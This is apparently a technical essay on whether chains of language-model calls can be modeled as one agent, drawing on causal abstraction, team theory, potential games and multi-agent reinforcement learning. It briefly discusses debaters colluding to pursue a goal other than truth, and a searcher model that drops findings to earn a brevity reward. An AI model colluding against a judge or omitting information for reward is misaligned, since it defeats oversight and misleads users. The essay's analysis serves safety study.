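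The modeler first chooses a variable alignment, which specifies the detailed variables that make up each variable of the simple model. Each detailed variable belongs to one simple variable or to none. Here N and R together form the merged agent's answer. The product's condition X, the purchase B and the pipeline's score each remain a separate variable. Under SPLIT, the pipeline's score is the writer's payoff, and the simple model omits the searcher's payoff for short notes.

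Next, the value mapping, τ, translates outcomes by keeping only the answer from each pair of note and answer. Differences in what τ discards, such as the length of the notes, can't affect how the simple model does in the later test.

The intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in rules, distributions and payoffs into changes in the single-agent model. Suppose someone programs the searcher to report its finding and the writer to recommend the product exactly when the note reads "works". ω translates this pair of rules into a merged agent that recommends exactly the products that work. Different pairs of rules can have the same translation. Some changes may have no translation, and the test skips those.

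The simple model is a valid abstraction if these choices satisfy the consistency equation:

$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}};\,\tilde{\mathbf{y}})}\big(\tau(\mathbf{V})\big)\;=\;\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^{*};\,\omega(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}))}\big(\mathbf{V}^{*}\big)$$

The left side is the first route, in which someone makes the change **ỹ** in the detailed game, the parts settle into an equilibrium, and τ translates the outcome. On the right side, ω translates the change and the merged agent responds to it. S is the set of equilibria. A game can have several equilibria, so each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must be identical. The equation must hold for every combination of changes that has a translation, including no change.

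A strong abstraction requires every setting of the rules, distributions and payoffs in the simple model to be the translation of something in the detailed model. Without this requirement, the simple model could make predictions about things with no counterpart in the detailed model, such as a reward for accuracy.

### What makes the merged node an agent

The merged node in a valid abstraction is an agent only if it also chooses rationally. Jørgensen and colleagues define rational choice relative to a utility and a standard of rationality, usually best response. The node's rule must meet that standard under every possible setting of the other rules, distributions and payoffs.

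This definition is too broad because it allows the utility to be constant. An agent that gets 0 whatever happens does equally well with every rule, so every rule is a best response, and even the search tool qualifies as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing something this way leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no real predictions. Abstraction in general has the same problem. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a laboratory that can replace its detailed model with one that has an error of about 0.385, or with one that has zero error but carries no information because it has only a single possible state.

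Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two contexts when its observations are the same. The search tool fails this test and the trained writer passes, as in the adaptation test.

The stricter definition excludes systems that never respond to their context, but it still admits those that respond arbitrarily. For example, a script could swap the pipeline's recommendations and warnings at randomly chosen settings of the payoff. Its behavior depends on the context, and all its rules are best responses under a constant utility, so it would count as a non-trivial agent. The modeler can avoid this by naming a utility that makes some rules worse than others, such as the pipeline's score, and testing the merged node against it.

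### Changing what the pipeline earns

When the pipeline earns 1 per purchase, the merged agent recommends every product, and so do the parts under both JOINT and SPLIT. Logs of answers and purchases would look the same in all three cases. The table shows what happens after changes, once everyone except the users has had time to adapt. Under SPLIT, changing what the pipeline earns changes the writer's payoff, but the searcher still earns 1 for a short note.

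| Change | Merged agent | Parts under SPLIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | recommends every product | recommend every product |
| Product works with probability 0.4 | recommends every product | recommend every product |
| Users buy only what the pipeline warns against | always warns | always warn |
| Pipeline earns 1 when the user doesn't buy | always warns | always warn |
| Pipeline earns 1 when its answer matches X | answers correctly every time and scores 1.0 | recommend every product and score 0.6 |

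In the last row, a correct answer is a recommendation for a product that works or a warning against one that fails. The merged agent sees the search result and is always right. Under SPLIT, the searcher leaves its finding out to keep the note short. The writer knows only that the product works with probability 0.6, so its best guess is to recommend the product, which is correct 60% of the time.

The models agree in the other rows because the payoff there depends only on whether the user buys, so losing the search result does not lower the pipeline's payoff. The merged model fits everything a developer would observe under the sales reward and still matches SPLIT under three interventions, but it fails under the fourth, so it is not a valid abstraction of SPLIT.

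The single-agent model isn't quite exact for JOINT either. If the searcher and the writer both earn 1 for a correct answer, they can score 1.0, but they can also get stuck at 0.6, with the searcher writing uninformative notes and the writer ignoring them. Jørgensen and colleagues give a similar example of two players with a shared payoff.

The result also depends on how the developer introduces the new reward. Rewarding only the writer for accuracy leaves the score at 0.6, while rewarding both parts makes 1.0 possible. "Reward the pipeline for accuracy" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol". *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) addresses this ambiguity by requiring the modeler to state how people carry out each high-level intervention in practice. A model with only total cholesterol has a smaller error if doctors prescribe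 only a few diets with similar effects. Similarly, merging the parts into one agent is safer if the developer always changes all the rewards together than if they tune each call separately.

### Can a different translation rescue the merger?

Jørgensen and colleagues place no restrictions on ω beyond the alignment, and they believe that any others should come from the context. This restores some of the freedom that Beckers and Halpern took away from the modeler. For example, a modeler who wants the merged model of SPLIT to match the separate parts can translate "the writer earns 1 for a correct answer" into a different payoff for the merged agent, which earns 1 for recommending a working product, 0 for recommending a failing one and −1 for any warning. The merged agent then recommends everything and earns 1 with probability 0.6, as the parts do.

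The trick fails when the modeler combines this change with a second one that lowers the probability that the product works to 0.4. The uninformed writer then does best by always warning, but the merged agent with the doctored payoff keeps recommending. An agent that sees X decides separately about working and failing products, so their frequencies don't affect its choice, while a writer that knows nothing about the individual product has only those frequencies to go by. Changing the payoff can't hide this difference unless it leaves the merged agent indifferent. Because the equation covers combinations of changes, it protects against convenient translations, provided the modeler doesn't exclude the revealing changes from the start.

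A different single agent does pass the test. The modeler can leave the searcher and its note out of the alignment and treat the writer alone as the agent, which then doesn't see X. This agent recommends every product when the probability is 0.6 and warns against every product when it is 0.4, just as the parts do under the accuracy reward. The SPLIT pipeline therefore behaves like a single agent without a search tool. But this model can't represent a change in the searcher's reward, so the developer can't use it to predict that the obvious repair, rewarding the searcher for full notes, would raise the score.

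### Pipelines whose parts never respond

One result in the paper, Proposition 16, lets a modeler rule out a merged agent by looking only at the parts. It has three conditions:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The value mapping never gives two different inputs to the merged node the same translation.
- Every part that goes into the merged node keeps the same rule, whatever happens to the other rules, distributions and payoffs.

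If all three conditions hold, the merged node is not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could create any two contexts of the simple model in the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both contexts, so they turn the same inputs into the same outputs with the same probabilities. The second condition preserves this after translation. The consistency equation then implies that the merged node behaves the same way in both contexts, whereas a non-trivial agent behaves differently in at least two.

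A modeler can easily violate the condition on inputs by grouping inputs that a component treats differently. Suppose a frozen writer recommends a product only if the searcher's note reads "works", but the modeler groups these notes with notes that contain no finding and labels both "no bad news". If the developer trains the searcher to report everything, every "no bad news" note reads "works", and the writer always recommends the product. If the developer instead trains the searcher to be brief, those notes all lack the finding, so the writer never recommends it. In the simple model, the writer seems to adapt to the searcher's reward, although its rule has not changed.

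The proposition implies that a pipeline consisting only of frozen model calls and fixed code can't acquire a goal, in the sense of the definition, merely because someone connects its parts. But the modeler has to be sure that the parts never adapt. A pipeline with frozen weights may still adapt if it records which answers led to sales and reads the record before the next request. The verdict depends on whether the modeler treats the record as part of a rule or as an input, as with the writer's instructions in the adaptation test.

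The proposition also doesn't apply if even one part responds. It concerns agency, not harm. For example, a writer that a developer trained on sales and then froze meets the third condition but keeps recommending products that fail.

### When the match is only approximate

Few real pipelines will satisfy the consistency equation exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of error. For each intervention ι, one computes the distance d between the outcomes of the two routes. Their error is the distance for the worst intervention, and it is zero exactly when the abstraction is exact. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, instead take an average, with weights η that reflect how much each intervention matters to the user:

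$$e_{\text{worst}}=\max_{\iota}\,d_{\iota}\qquad\qquad e_{\text{average}}=\sum_{\iota}\eta(\iota)\,d_{\iota}$$

For the merged model of SPLIT, let the distance be the share of products on which the two models give different answers. It is 0 in the first four rows of the table of changes and 0.4 in the last, because there the models disagree about every product that fails. The worst-case error is therefore 0.4, while the equally weighted average over the five rows is 0.08. A developer who considered a reward for accuracy unlikely would give the last row less weight and get an even lower average. Dyer and colleagues warn that a low average can hide a large error for a particular intervention.

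In their experiment, they simulated an epidemic on a grid, where people infect their neighbors, and trained models that need less computation to imitate the simulation. They trained one version of their best model only on runs without lockdowns and another on runs with and without them. On new runs without lockdowns, the first version's error was about 30% lower than the second's. On a test set that included lockdowns, its error was about 5.5 times as high, and in one case it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. The merged model of SPLIT fails for a similar reason. When a pipeline earns its reward from sales, its data contain no case in which the search result matters.

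The error can also depend on the environment. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines a measure that combines errors across environments as well as interventions. In the product-advice pipeline with the accuracy reward, the models' predictions differ for whichever products are rarer, working or failing. For a product that works 95% of the time, the error is only 0.05. A developer who tested the merger only on reliable products would conclude it is nearly exact.

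### A simulation with countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested approximate abstraction on simulated countries, asking whether one can treat each country as a single agent when its citizens vote on how much to pollute. The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizen i of country c has the utility

$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. Citizens gain from some pollution at home and lose from pollution worldwide. The interventions lower the a of individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

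In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The simple model has five players, each with a utility of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate between the two models, turning the changes to all the citizens into one number per country. They then compared the simple model's predictions with the true pollution levels for 500 new interventions, using a prediction of no change as the baseline.

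| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the researchers knew in advance that each country would behave exactly like one agent. The result mainly shows that the network can learn a translation already known to exist. The median vote is more informative because there was no guarantee that a single utility would fit.

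Under the random-dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. Treating countries as agents gave worse predictions under this rule than the baseline of predicting no change. It is hard to tell how much of this error comes from a lack of collective agency, because the consistency equation compares probability distributions, while the researchers measured errors on individual outcomes. Those outcomes depend on which citizen is drawn, which no model of the country as a whole could predict. The baseline's error is also almost four times as large under this rule as under the others.

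A developer could use the same method on a pipeline by varying the reward of each call, retraining, fitting one utility to the results and checking it on new reward changes. Each reward change would require a training run, whereas the whole voting study runs in a few minutes on a laptop.

### What is missing for language models

Jørgensen and colleagues did not test their definition on language models, but an appendix suggests how others might. Their main example is debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method relies on the debaters being opponents. If they colluded, they would form a collective agent with some goal other than the truth, and the researchers hope that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out. The proposition offers little help when developers train the debaters to win, because the debaters' rules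 then respond to the reward, so the third condition fails.

The appendix also discusses agents that learn at the same time. A modeler can relax the standard of rationality from best response to nearly optimal play, or to whatever the training method produces. To simplify a large system, a modeler can also treat each fully trained policy as a single move in a bigger game. In the product-advice pipeline, the searcher would then have two moves, "trained for brevity" and "trained for full reports". But the framework describes only equilibria, and these agents may cycle through strategies without ever reaching an equilibrium.

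No published reply or follow-up seems to have appeared. The paper leaves open when collective agency will emerge, and it offers no general procedure for finding the alignment and the mappings. The lack of a procedure is a serious problem for language models. In the product-advice pipeline, a modeler can write out τ by hand because the searcher has three possible notes and the writer two possible answers. But real model calls exchange free text, so someone would first have to decide which of the many possible texts count as the same note.

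## Do the parts need the same objective to count as one agent?

The merged model of SPLIT failed under the accuracy reward because the searcher's payoff still came from short notes. However, parts don't always need the same objective to count as one agent, and having the same objective isn't always enough. Parts with different payoffs can sometimes behave just like a single agent with a utility function that none of them has, and parts that share a payoff can settle on a worse result than a merged agent would choose.

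### One payoff, two stable outcomes

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two players who share a payoff but can't be merged. To put it in terms of the pipeline, suppose that notes can have either of two formats. Format 0 is a single word, and format 1 is a longer record that also names the source. The searcher chooses which format to write, and the writer chooses which format to read. If the two choices differ, the note is useless. Both parts earn the same payoff:

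| | Writer reads format 0 | Writer reads format 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher writes format 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Searcher writes format 1 | 0 | 2 |

A merged agent makes both choices, so it picks format 1 and gets a payoff of 2. With separate players, both formats are stable. If both players use format 0, neither gains by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The detailed game therefore has two equilibria, while the merged model has one. A valid abstraction must have the same equilibria as the detailed game, so the merger fails even though the parts have no conflict of interest.

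Jørgensen and colleagues allow each player only the rules "always 0" and "always 1". If the parts can also choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which each picks format 1 with probability 1/3. The payoff then averages 2/3, which is less than the parts get when both use the same format.

### Choosing as if the other part will adapt

The parts can again be merged into one agent if they use first-mover rationality, which Jørgensen and colleagues define as an alternative to best response. Each part picks the rule that would be best if the other agents then adapted to it, rather than taking the other part's rule as given. To do this, the part needs beliefs about which other nodes are agents and what their utilities are.

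In the example, the searcher works out that if it writes format 0, the writer will read format 0 and both will earn 1. If it writes format 1, the writer will read format 1 and both will earn 2. It therefore chooses format 1. In symbols, where u is the shared payoff and d₁ and d₂ are the choices of the searcher and the writer, the searcher picks

$$d_1\in\arg\max_{d_1}\;\max_{d_2}\;u(d_1,d_2)$$

The inner maximum is the writer's response. The same reasoning leads the writer to format 1 too, so only one outcome is left. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the merged agent is now a strong abstraction of the two parts, provided the parts have correct beliefs about each other. If two formats are equally good, the parts must also break the tie in the same way.

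Each part acts as if it moves first, which can't be true of both. This does no harm when they share a payoff, but it can do harm when they don't. In the game called the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together. The first gets 2 if they both go to the opera and 1 if they both go to the football. The second gets 1 for the opera and 2 for the football. Both get 0 if they go to different places. If both reason as first movers, each goes to their own favorite and both get 0.

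First movers also do badly with a partner that has stopped adapting. Suppose a developer hard-codes the searcher to write format 0. A writer that best-responds will switch to format 0 and earn 1, but a first mover that still models the searcher as adaptive will keep reading format 1 and earn 0.

Ordinary training does not produce first movers, because each update improves a part against the current behavior of the others. A developer could come closer to producing one by fixing the searcher to each format in turn, retraining the writer each time, and keeping the better searcher-writer pair.

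### A human and a robot with the same utility

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns decisions to the same agent if they respond to the same payoff node, so it can merge separate agents that share a payoff. In an assistance game, a human and a robot make two decisions each. The human knows their own preferences, but the robot can only observe what the human does. All four decisions affect the utility that the human and robot share, so the algorithm returns one agent with four decisions, although the true diagram has two agents.

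Kenton and colleagues think the algorithm gets the dependencies between decision rules right and errs only in assigning decisions to agents. They suggest a possible fix based on sufficient recall, which an agent has if its own decision rules do not depend on one another in a circle. In the assistance game, the robot's best rule depends on how the human's actions reflect the human's preferences, and the human's best rule depends on how the robot will react. A single agent that made all four decisions would therefore lack sufficient recall, which is a reason to draw two agents.

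The same condition gives sensible answers for the product-advice pipeline when the training code computes one reward for both parts. If the reward is for sales, the searcher's best rule depends on the writer's, but not vice versa. This dependence isn't circular, so the parts stay merged, and they do sell as much as a merged agent would. If the reward is for correct answers, the writer's best rule depends on what the searcher's notes mean, and the searcher's depends on how the writer will interpret them. This dependence is circular, so the condition separates the parts. This is also the case in which they can get stuck with uninformative notes and a score of 0.6.

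The repair is still only a suggestion. Its condition would wrongly count some single agents as two, because a single agent that forgets what it saw earlier can also have circular rules.

### What economists proved about teams

Economists studied this problem long before anyone built pipelines of language models. In the 1950s, Jacob Marschak began to develop a theory of teams, groups whose members share a payoff but have different information. Team theorists distinguish two standards for a joint policy γ with expected payoff J:

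$$\text{person-by-person optimal:}\quad J(\gamma_i,\gamma_{-i})\ge J(\gamma_i',\gamma_{-i})\ \text{ for every member } i \text{ and every } \gamma_i'$$

$$\text{team-optimal:}\quad J(\gamma)\ge J(\gamma')\ \text{ for every joint policy } \gamma'$$

A policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it alone, that is, if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with a shared payoff. Every team-optimal policy is person-by-person optimal, but the converse is false, as format 0 shows.

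In 1962 Roy Radner found conditions under which the two standards coincide. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) summarizes the result. The team must be static, meaning that what each member observes depends only on outside chance events and not on what other members do. The cost, which is the negative of the payoff, must be a smooth and strictly convex function of the members' actions. The policy that no member can improve alone is then unique and is the best joint policy.

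Later work relaxed these conditions. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), Radner's theorem also assumes local finiteness, a technical condition that fails in some applications, but Krainak and colleagues found weaker conditions that can replace it. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) shows that the cost needs to be convex only on average, given the members' information.

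Convexity matters because a smooth convex cost has no false bottoms: if no member can lower it alone, nobody can lower it by moving several members together. The note formats lack this property. Let p be the probability that the searcher writes format 1 and q the probability that the writer reads it. The expected payoff is

$$f(p,q)=(1-p)(1-q)+2pq$$

If both parts move from format 0 to format 1 in step, so that p = q = t, the payoff is 1 − 2t + 3t². It falls from 1 at t = 0 to 2/3 at t = 1/3, then rises to 2 at t = 1, so the parts have to pass through lower payoffs to reach the better format.

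The product-advice pipeline also fails Radner's other condition, that the team be static, because the writer observes a note that the searcher has written. For static teams with quadratic costs and normally distributed uncertainty, linear rules that no member can improve alone are also the best joint policy. But Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that in a two-step version, where the first member's action affects what the second observes, a nonlinear policy can beat every linear one. Witsenhausen also developed a method for rewriting some sequential teams as static ones, and *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* uses it to prove that certain sequential teams have a best joint policy, though this doesn't guarantee that the parts will find it.

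Radner's theorem is therefore of little direct use for language models, whose actions are pieces of text. It is useful as a warning that a shared reward doesn't justify treating the parts of a pipeline as a single perfect optimizer unless someone has shown that the pipeline satisfies conditions like the theorem's.

### Different payoffs, one function

Parts with different payoffs can nevertheless act like one agent. The clearest cases are exact potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in *Potential Games* (1996). A game belongs to this class if there is a single function P, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice:

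$$u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})=P(a_i',a_{-i})-P(a_i,a_{-i})$$

This must hold for every player i, every pair of choices and every combination of the others' choices.

Suppose the searcher and the writer can each check their work before passing it on. Each check improves the answer, which adds 2 to each part's payoff, but it also subtracts 3 from the payoff of the part that does it. Each cell below gives the searcher's payoff, the writer's payoff and the potential.

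| | Writer skips the check | Writer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher skips the check | 0, 0 (P = 0) | 2, −1 (P = −1) |
| Searcher checks | −1, 2 (P = −1) | 1, 1 (P = −2) |

A part that starts checking loses 1 whatever the other does, and P also falls by 1. The separate parts therefore both skip the check, as does a merged agent with utility P. If the developer changes the benefit of checking or the penalty for it, P changes too and still predicts what the parts will do. One can merge the two parts even though their payoffs differ.

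P does not track the parts' payoffs when both parts change at once. If both start checking, each gains 1, but P falls by 2. A merged agent with utility P would therefore reject a change that benefits both parts. An agent that maximized the sum of their payoffs would check everything, but this wrongly predicts what the parts do when they choose separately.

In a finite potential game, improving one part at a time always ends. Each improvement raises P, and there are only finitely many combinations of choices, so the parts eventually reach a combination that no part can improve on alone. That combination may not have the highest P. The note-format example is a potential game in which P is the shared payoff, and its parts can get stuck at format 0 even though another combination has a higher P.

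Many pipelines with mixed scoring come close to this form. Suppose both parts of the product-advice pipeline earn 1 for a correct answer, and the searcher earns an extra 0.1 for a short note that omits the finding. The potential is the score for correct answers plus the searcher's bonus. It is highest, at 1.06, when the searcher reports only failures and the writer takes a short note to mean that the product works, because the answers are then always correct and 60% of the notes are short. The opposite code, in which a short note means failure, gives 1.04, and neither part can switch codes alone. A third stable outcome, in which the searcher never reports anything and the writer recommends every product regardless of the note, gives 0.7. A merged agent with this potential as its utility would choose the first outcome, while separate parts could end up in any of the three.

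A real language model is less likely to stay at 0.7, since it has already learned what "fails" means and would probably respond to the word even if no note in training had contained it. Earlier training can therefore affect which equilibrium the parts reach.

The question-answering pipeline of Chen and colleagues has nearly this form, with a shared score and a separate penalty for each module. The potential would be exact only if each penalty depended on that module's own rule and nothing else. The selector's penalty for badly formatted document numbers may also depend on which documents the rewriter's sub-questions retrieve. But Chen and colleagues report that the penalties are mostly zero, so the potential is close to the shared score.

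SPLIT has no exact potential, and a simple test shows why. Go around any four combinations of choices, changing one part at a time, and add up the gains of whichever part is changing. In an exact potential game the total is zero. Under SPLIT with the sales reward, start from short notes and a writer that always recommends, with users who follow the answer:

1. The searcher switches to full notes and loses 1.
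2. The writer starts recommending only when the note reads "works" and loses 0.4.
3. The searcher returns to short notes and gains 1.
4. The writer, which now warns against everything, returns to recommending everything and gains 1.

The total is 0.6. The notes affect how much the writer gains from a change of rule, but the searcher's payoff does not include this effect.

### Where a group's utility could come from

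A potential is a by-product of the parts' payoffs. One can also start from what a rational group should want. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three premises, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

- Each member ranks lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities, by expected utility.
- The group ranks the same lotteries by expected utility too.
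- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

$$W=\sum_i w_iU_i+\text{constant}$$

All the weights are positive under a stronger version of the last premise, in which the group also prefers any option that makes some members better off and none worse off.

The theorem restricts the form a group utility can take, but it doesn't imply that the members will act on that utility. In the checking example, every sum with equal positive weights is highest with two checks, but the parts make none when they choose separately. To get two checks, someone has to change how the parts choose, as the payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote did for the simulated countries.

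The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose the searcher thinks a product works with probability 0.9 and the writer thinks the probability is 0.1. They can make a bet in which the searcher gains s if the product works and loses s if it fails, while the writer loses t if it works and gains t if it fails. For any positive s and t, both expect to gain, so a group that respects its members' wishes should want the bet. A group that holds a single belief p and puts positive weights on both members values it at

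$$(w_1s-w_2t)(2p-1)$$

If p is above 0.5, this is negative for a large enough t. If p is below 0.5, it is negative for a large enough s. If p is exactly 0.5, it is always zero. So whatever the group's belief and weights, there is some bet that both members want and the group does not. The group can avoid this only by giving one member no weight, which makes the other a dictator and means the two have not really merged.

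Parts can have different information without causing this problem. Before the search, the searcher and the writer both assign a 0.6 probability to the product working, so they can agree on the value of any joint policy in advance. A MAID assumes this agreement, because all agents face the same distributions at the chance nodes. The assumption is less safe for a pipeline that combines models from different companies. One model might trust customer reviews while another treats most of them as fake, and no single belief and utility would then represent both.

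### Merging probability distributions

What if a part's beliefs and its goals are the same thing? Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and take its utility for an outcome to be the logarithm of the probability it assigns. They chose this utility because language models learn by raising the log-probability of their training text. A group's utility is the weighted sum of its members' utilities, the kind of sum Harsanyi's theorem calls for. Turning that sum back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool, in which Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

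$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_iP_i(o)^{\beta_i},\qquad \Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The gap Δ shows whether a subagent benefits from joining. It is positive if the subagent's average utility is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when the subagent does so alone.

As an example, take two subagents that influence the pipeline's answer. Both strongly favor recommending the product, but they disagree about the alternative.

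| | Recommend | Warn | Decline to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Subagent 2 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.898 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Simple average | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each subagent has an average utility of −0.462 on its own and −0.444 in the logarithmic pool, so both gain. The pool puts more weight on what they agree about. The simple average leaves each with −0.552, because it gives more probability to each one's lowest-utility answer.

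Lee and colleagues prove that these results are general. With a weighted average, a group can never make some members better off without making another worse off. They compare this rule to picking one member at random as dictator. With a logarithmic pool, two subagents with different distributions cannot both benefit when there are only two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member strictly gains. Some sets of subagents are still incompatible whatever the weights. Merging in stages can also hide a loss, because a subagent made up of smaller subagents can gain from joining a group while one of its own members loses.

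By this measure, two subagents with different distributions could never both gain from pooling in the product-advice pipeline, whose answer is either a recommendation or a warning. This results more from the pooling rule than from conflicting goals. The pool draws its answer at random, while an agent maximizing the summed utility would always choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose one subagent recommends with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. Both would be better off if the pipeline always recommended. The same holds in the three-answer example, where always recommending would give each subagent −0.151. A logarithmic pool is therefore not a merged agent in the best-response sense.

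The results also do little to identify which parts a system really has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zero probabilities can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents greater than one, so finding such a decomposition is not evidence that the subagents exist. They stress that the components need not correspond to circuits or personas inside a trained model. Their mathematics fits systems that add up the scores several models give to each possible next word, but in most pipelines one call writes text and another reads it.

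One of their results does apply to attempts to change a merged agent by strengthening one member. Suppose a developer raises the weight of a benevolent subagent by enough, keeps the pool's overall behavior close to what it was, and does not lower the weights of subagents that favor similar outcomes. Then the weight of some subagent with opposing tendencies has to rise. This result depends mostly on the requirement to keep the overall behavior close, since something has to offset the increase.

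### Training several model calls on one reward

Developers now train groups of language models on a shared reward, which gives some evidence about whether such groups behave like one agent. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models (1.7 billion parameters each). In one task, both models read a Reddit post, then one wrote a short summary and the other a detailed one, and neither saw the other's text. In another, each model wrote half of a paper's introduction from its abstract. The pair received a single reward based on the lengths of the texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words.

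The training method generates a group of G joint attempts at each task. It compares the return R of each attempt with the group's average and uses the difference to update both models:

$$\hat A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}R^{(k)}$$

Each model has its own weights and makes the texts it wrote in above-average attempts more likely. The table gives the returns as percentages.

| Method | Summaries | Introductions |
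|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two models, prompted, writing in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Two models, prompted, one reading the other's text | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Two models, prompted, with a round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| Two models trained on the shared reward | 94.5 | 93.1 |

The trained pair was also about three times as fast as the single model, because the two models write at the same time. These results show that two models can learn to fit their outputs together without communicating. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from coordination, because the baselines were not trained on the reward. A fairer baseline would be a single model trained on the same reward to write both texts.

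The note formats suggest that this method can settle on a joint policy that no part can improve alone, even when a better one exists. The searcher's training raises p, its probability of writing format 1, only if this increases the expected payoff f(p, q), where q is the writer's probability of reading format 1. The slope of f in p is 3q − 1, so p rises only if q is above one third. The same holds for the writer, with p and q swapped. If both probabilities start below one third, training takes both parts to format 0, although the payoff would be higher if both used format 1.

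Treating the two parts as one learner makes no difference, because the gradient of a shared reward over all the weights is just the two parts' gradients side by side. A single optimizer that adjusts both parts at once therefore gets stuck in the same place. A model that draws both formats together, from one distribution over the four possible pairs, would help because it could shift probability directly from the pair that earns 1 to the pair that earns 2, and every such shift would raise the payoff. The models that Liu and colleagues trained choose their texts separately, so their method improves the parts simultaneously but offers no guarantee of the best joint result. This hardly matters in their writing tasks, where returns of 93% and 94.5% leave little room for a joint policy to score higher on this reward.

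The pipeline of Chen and colleagues has more room for improvement. They first trained its three modules on example outputs, then trained them together on the mostly shared reward. The joint stage raised F1 from 44.69 to 48.29 on HotpotQA and from 42.97 to 46.40 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several documents. On AmbigQA, which has simpler questions, F1 rose from 46.71 to 48.59. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate training leaves the modules more poorly matched when the questions are harder.

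They also repeated the joint stage without training one of the modules. Training all three gave better results on every dataset than training any two. Leaving out the selector lowered results the least, probably because the generator learned to ignore irrelevant documents by itself. These experiments show that the modules adapt to one another, but not that three modules reach the best joint policy. The paper does not compare them with a single module.

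Sharing weights, as these modules do, doesn't remove the trap. If one network served as both searcher and writer and used format 1 with the same probability t in both roles, its payoff would be 1 − 2t + 3t². Training would still lead it to format 0 whenever t started below one third.

The training method can matter as much as the reward. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared a single critic for the whole group with a separate critic for each model. The two did about equally well on short writing tasks with frequent rewards, but the single critic did better on coding tasks with sparse rewards and on building games that lasted four turns. Both setups had the same objective, so the objective can't explain the difference. They also object that training models on individual rewards leads at best to a Nash equilibrium, with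 no guarantee of a global optimum. As the note formats show, a shared reward doesn't guarantee one either.

Some developers avoid a purely shared reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the method of training pairs on one reward doesn't directly address free-riding, since a model that contributes nothing gets the same update signal as its partner. The survey also describes a system that adds each agent's Shapley value, a measure of its average contribution, to the team's reward. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that Optimas, a method for improving systems with several components, achieves consistent gains without joint training.

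To check whether trained parts have reached the best joint policy, a developer can train the pipeline several times from different starting conventions, such as different note formats, and see whether the final scores differ. The developer can also force two parts of the finished pipeline to switch to a new convention together, then continue training. If the score ends up higher than retraining either part alone could achieve, the parts were stuck in the trap, and a merged agent that always finds the best joint policy was the wrong model for them.

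## What happens when the merged agent cannot remember what its parts saw?

A model call receives only the text that the orchestrator puts in its context window. If a modeler merges several calls with separate context windows into one agent, that agent has information at one decision that it lacks at the next. In the product-advice pipeline, the merged agent no longer has the search result when it chooses its recommendation, unless the note reports it.

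Game theorists usually assume that players never forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that this assumption often doesn't fit AI systems, though one might expect it to fit them better than people. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without storing anything about that person. A distributed system may have to act in one place before it learns what happened in another. A developer may test an agent in simulation and then deploy it without any record of how it behaved in those tests.

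### Perfect recall, sufficient recall and two ways to forget

An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be put in an order such that, at each one, it observes everything it observed and chose at the earlier ones. In symbols, for decisions D₁ to Dₘ in that order,

$$\mathbf{Pa}_{D_j}\cup\{D_j\}\;\subseteq\;\mathbf{Pa}_{D_k}\quad\text{whenever } j<k$$

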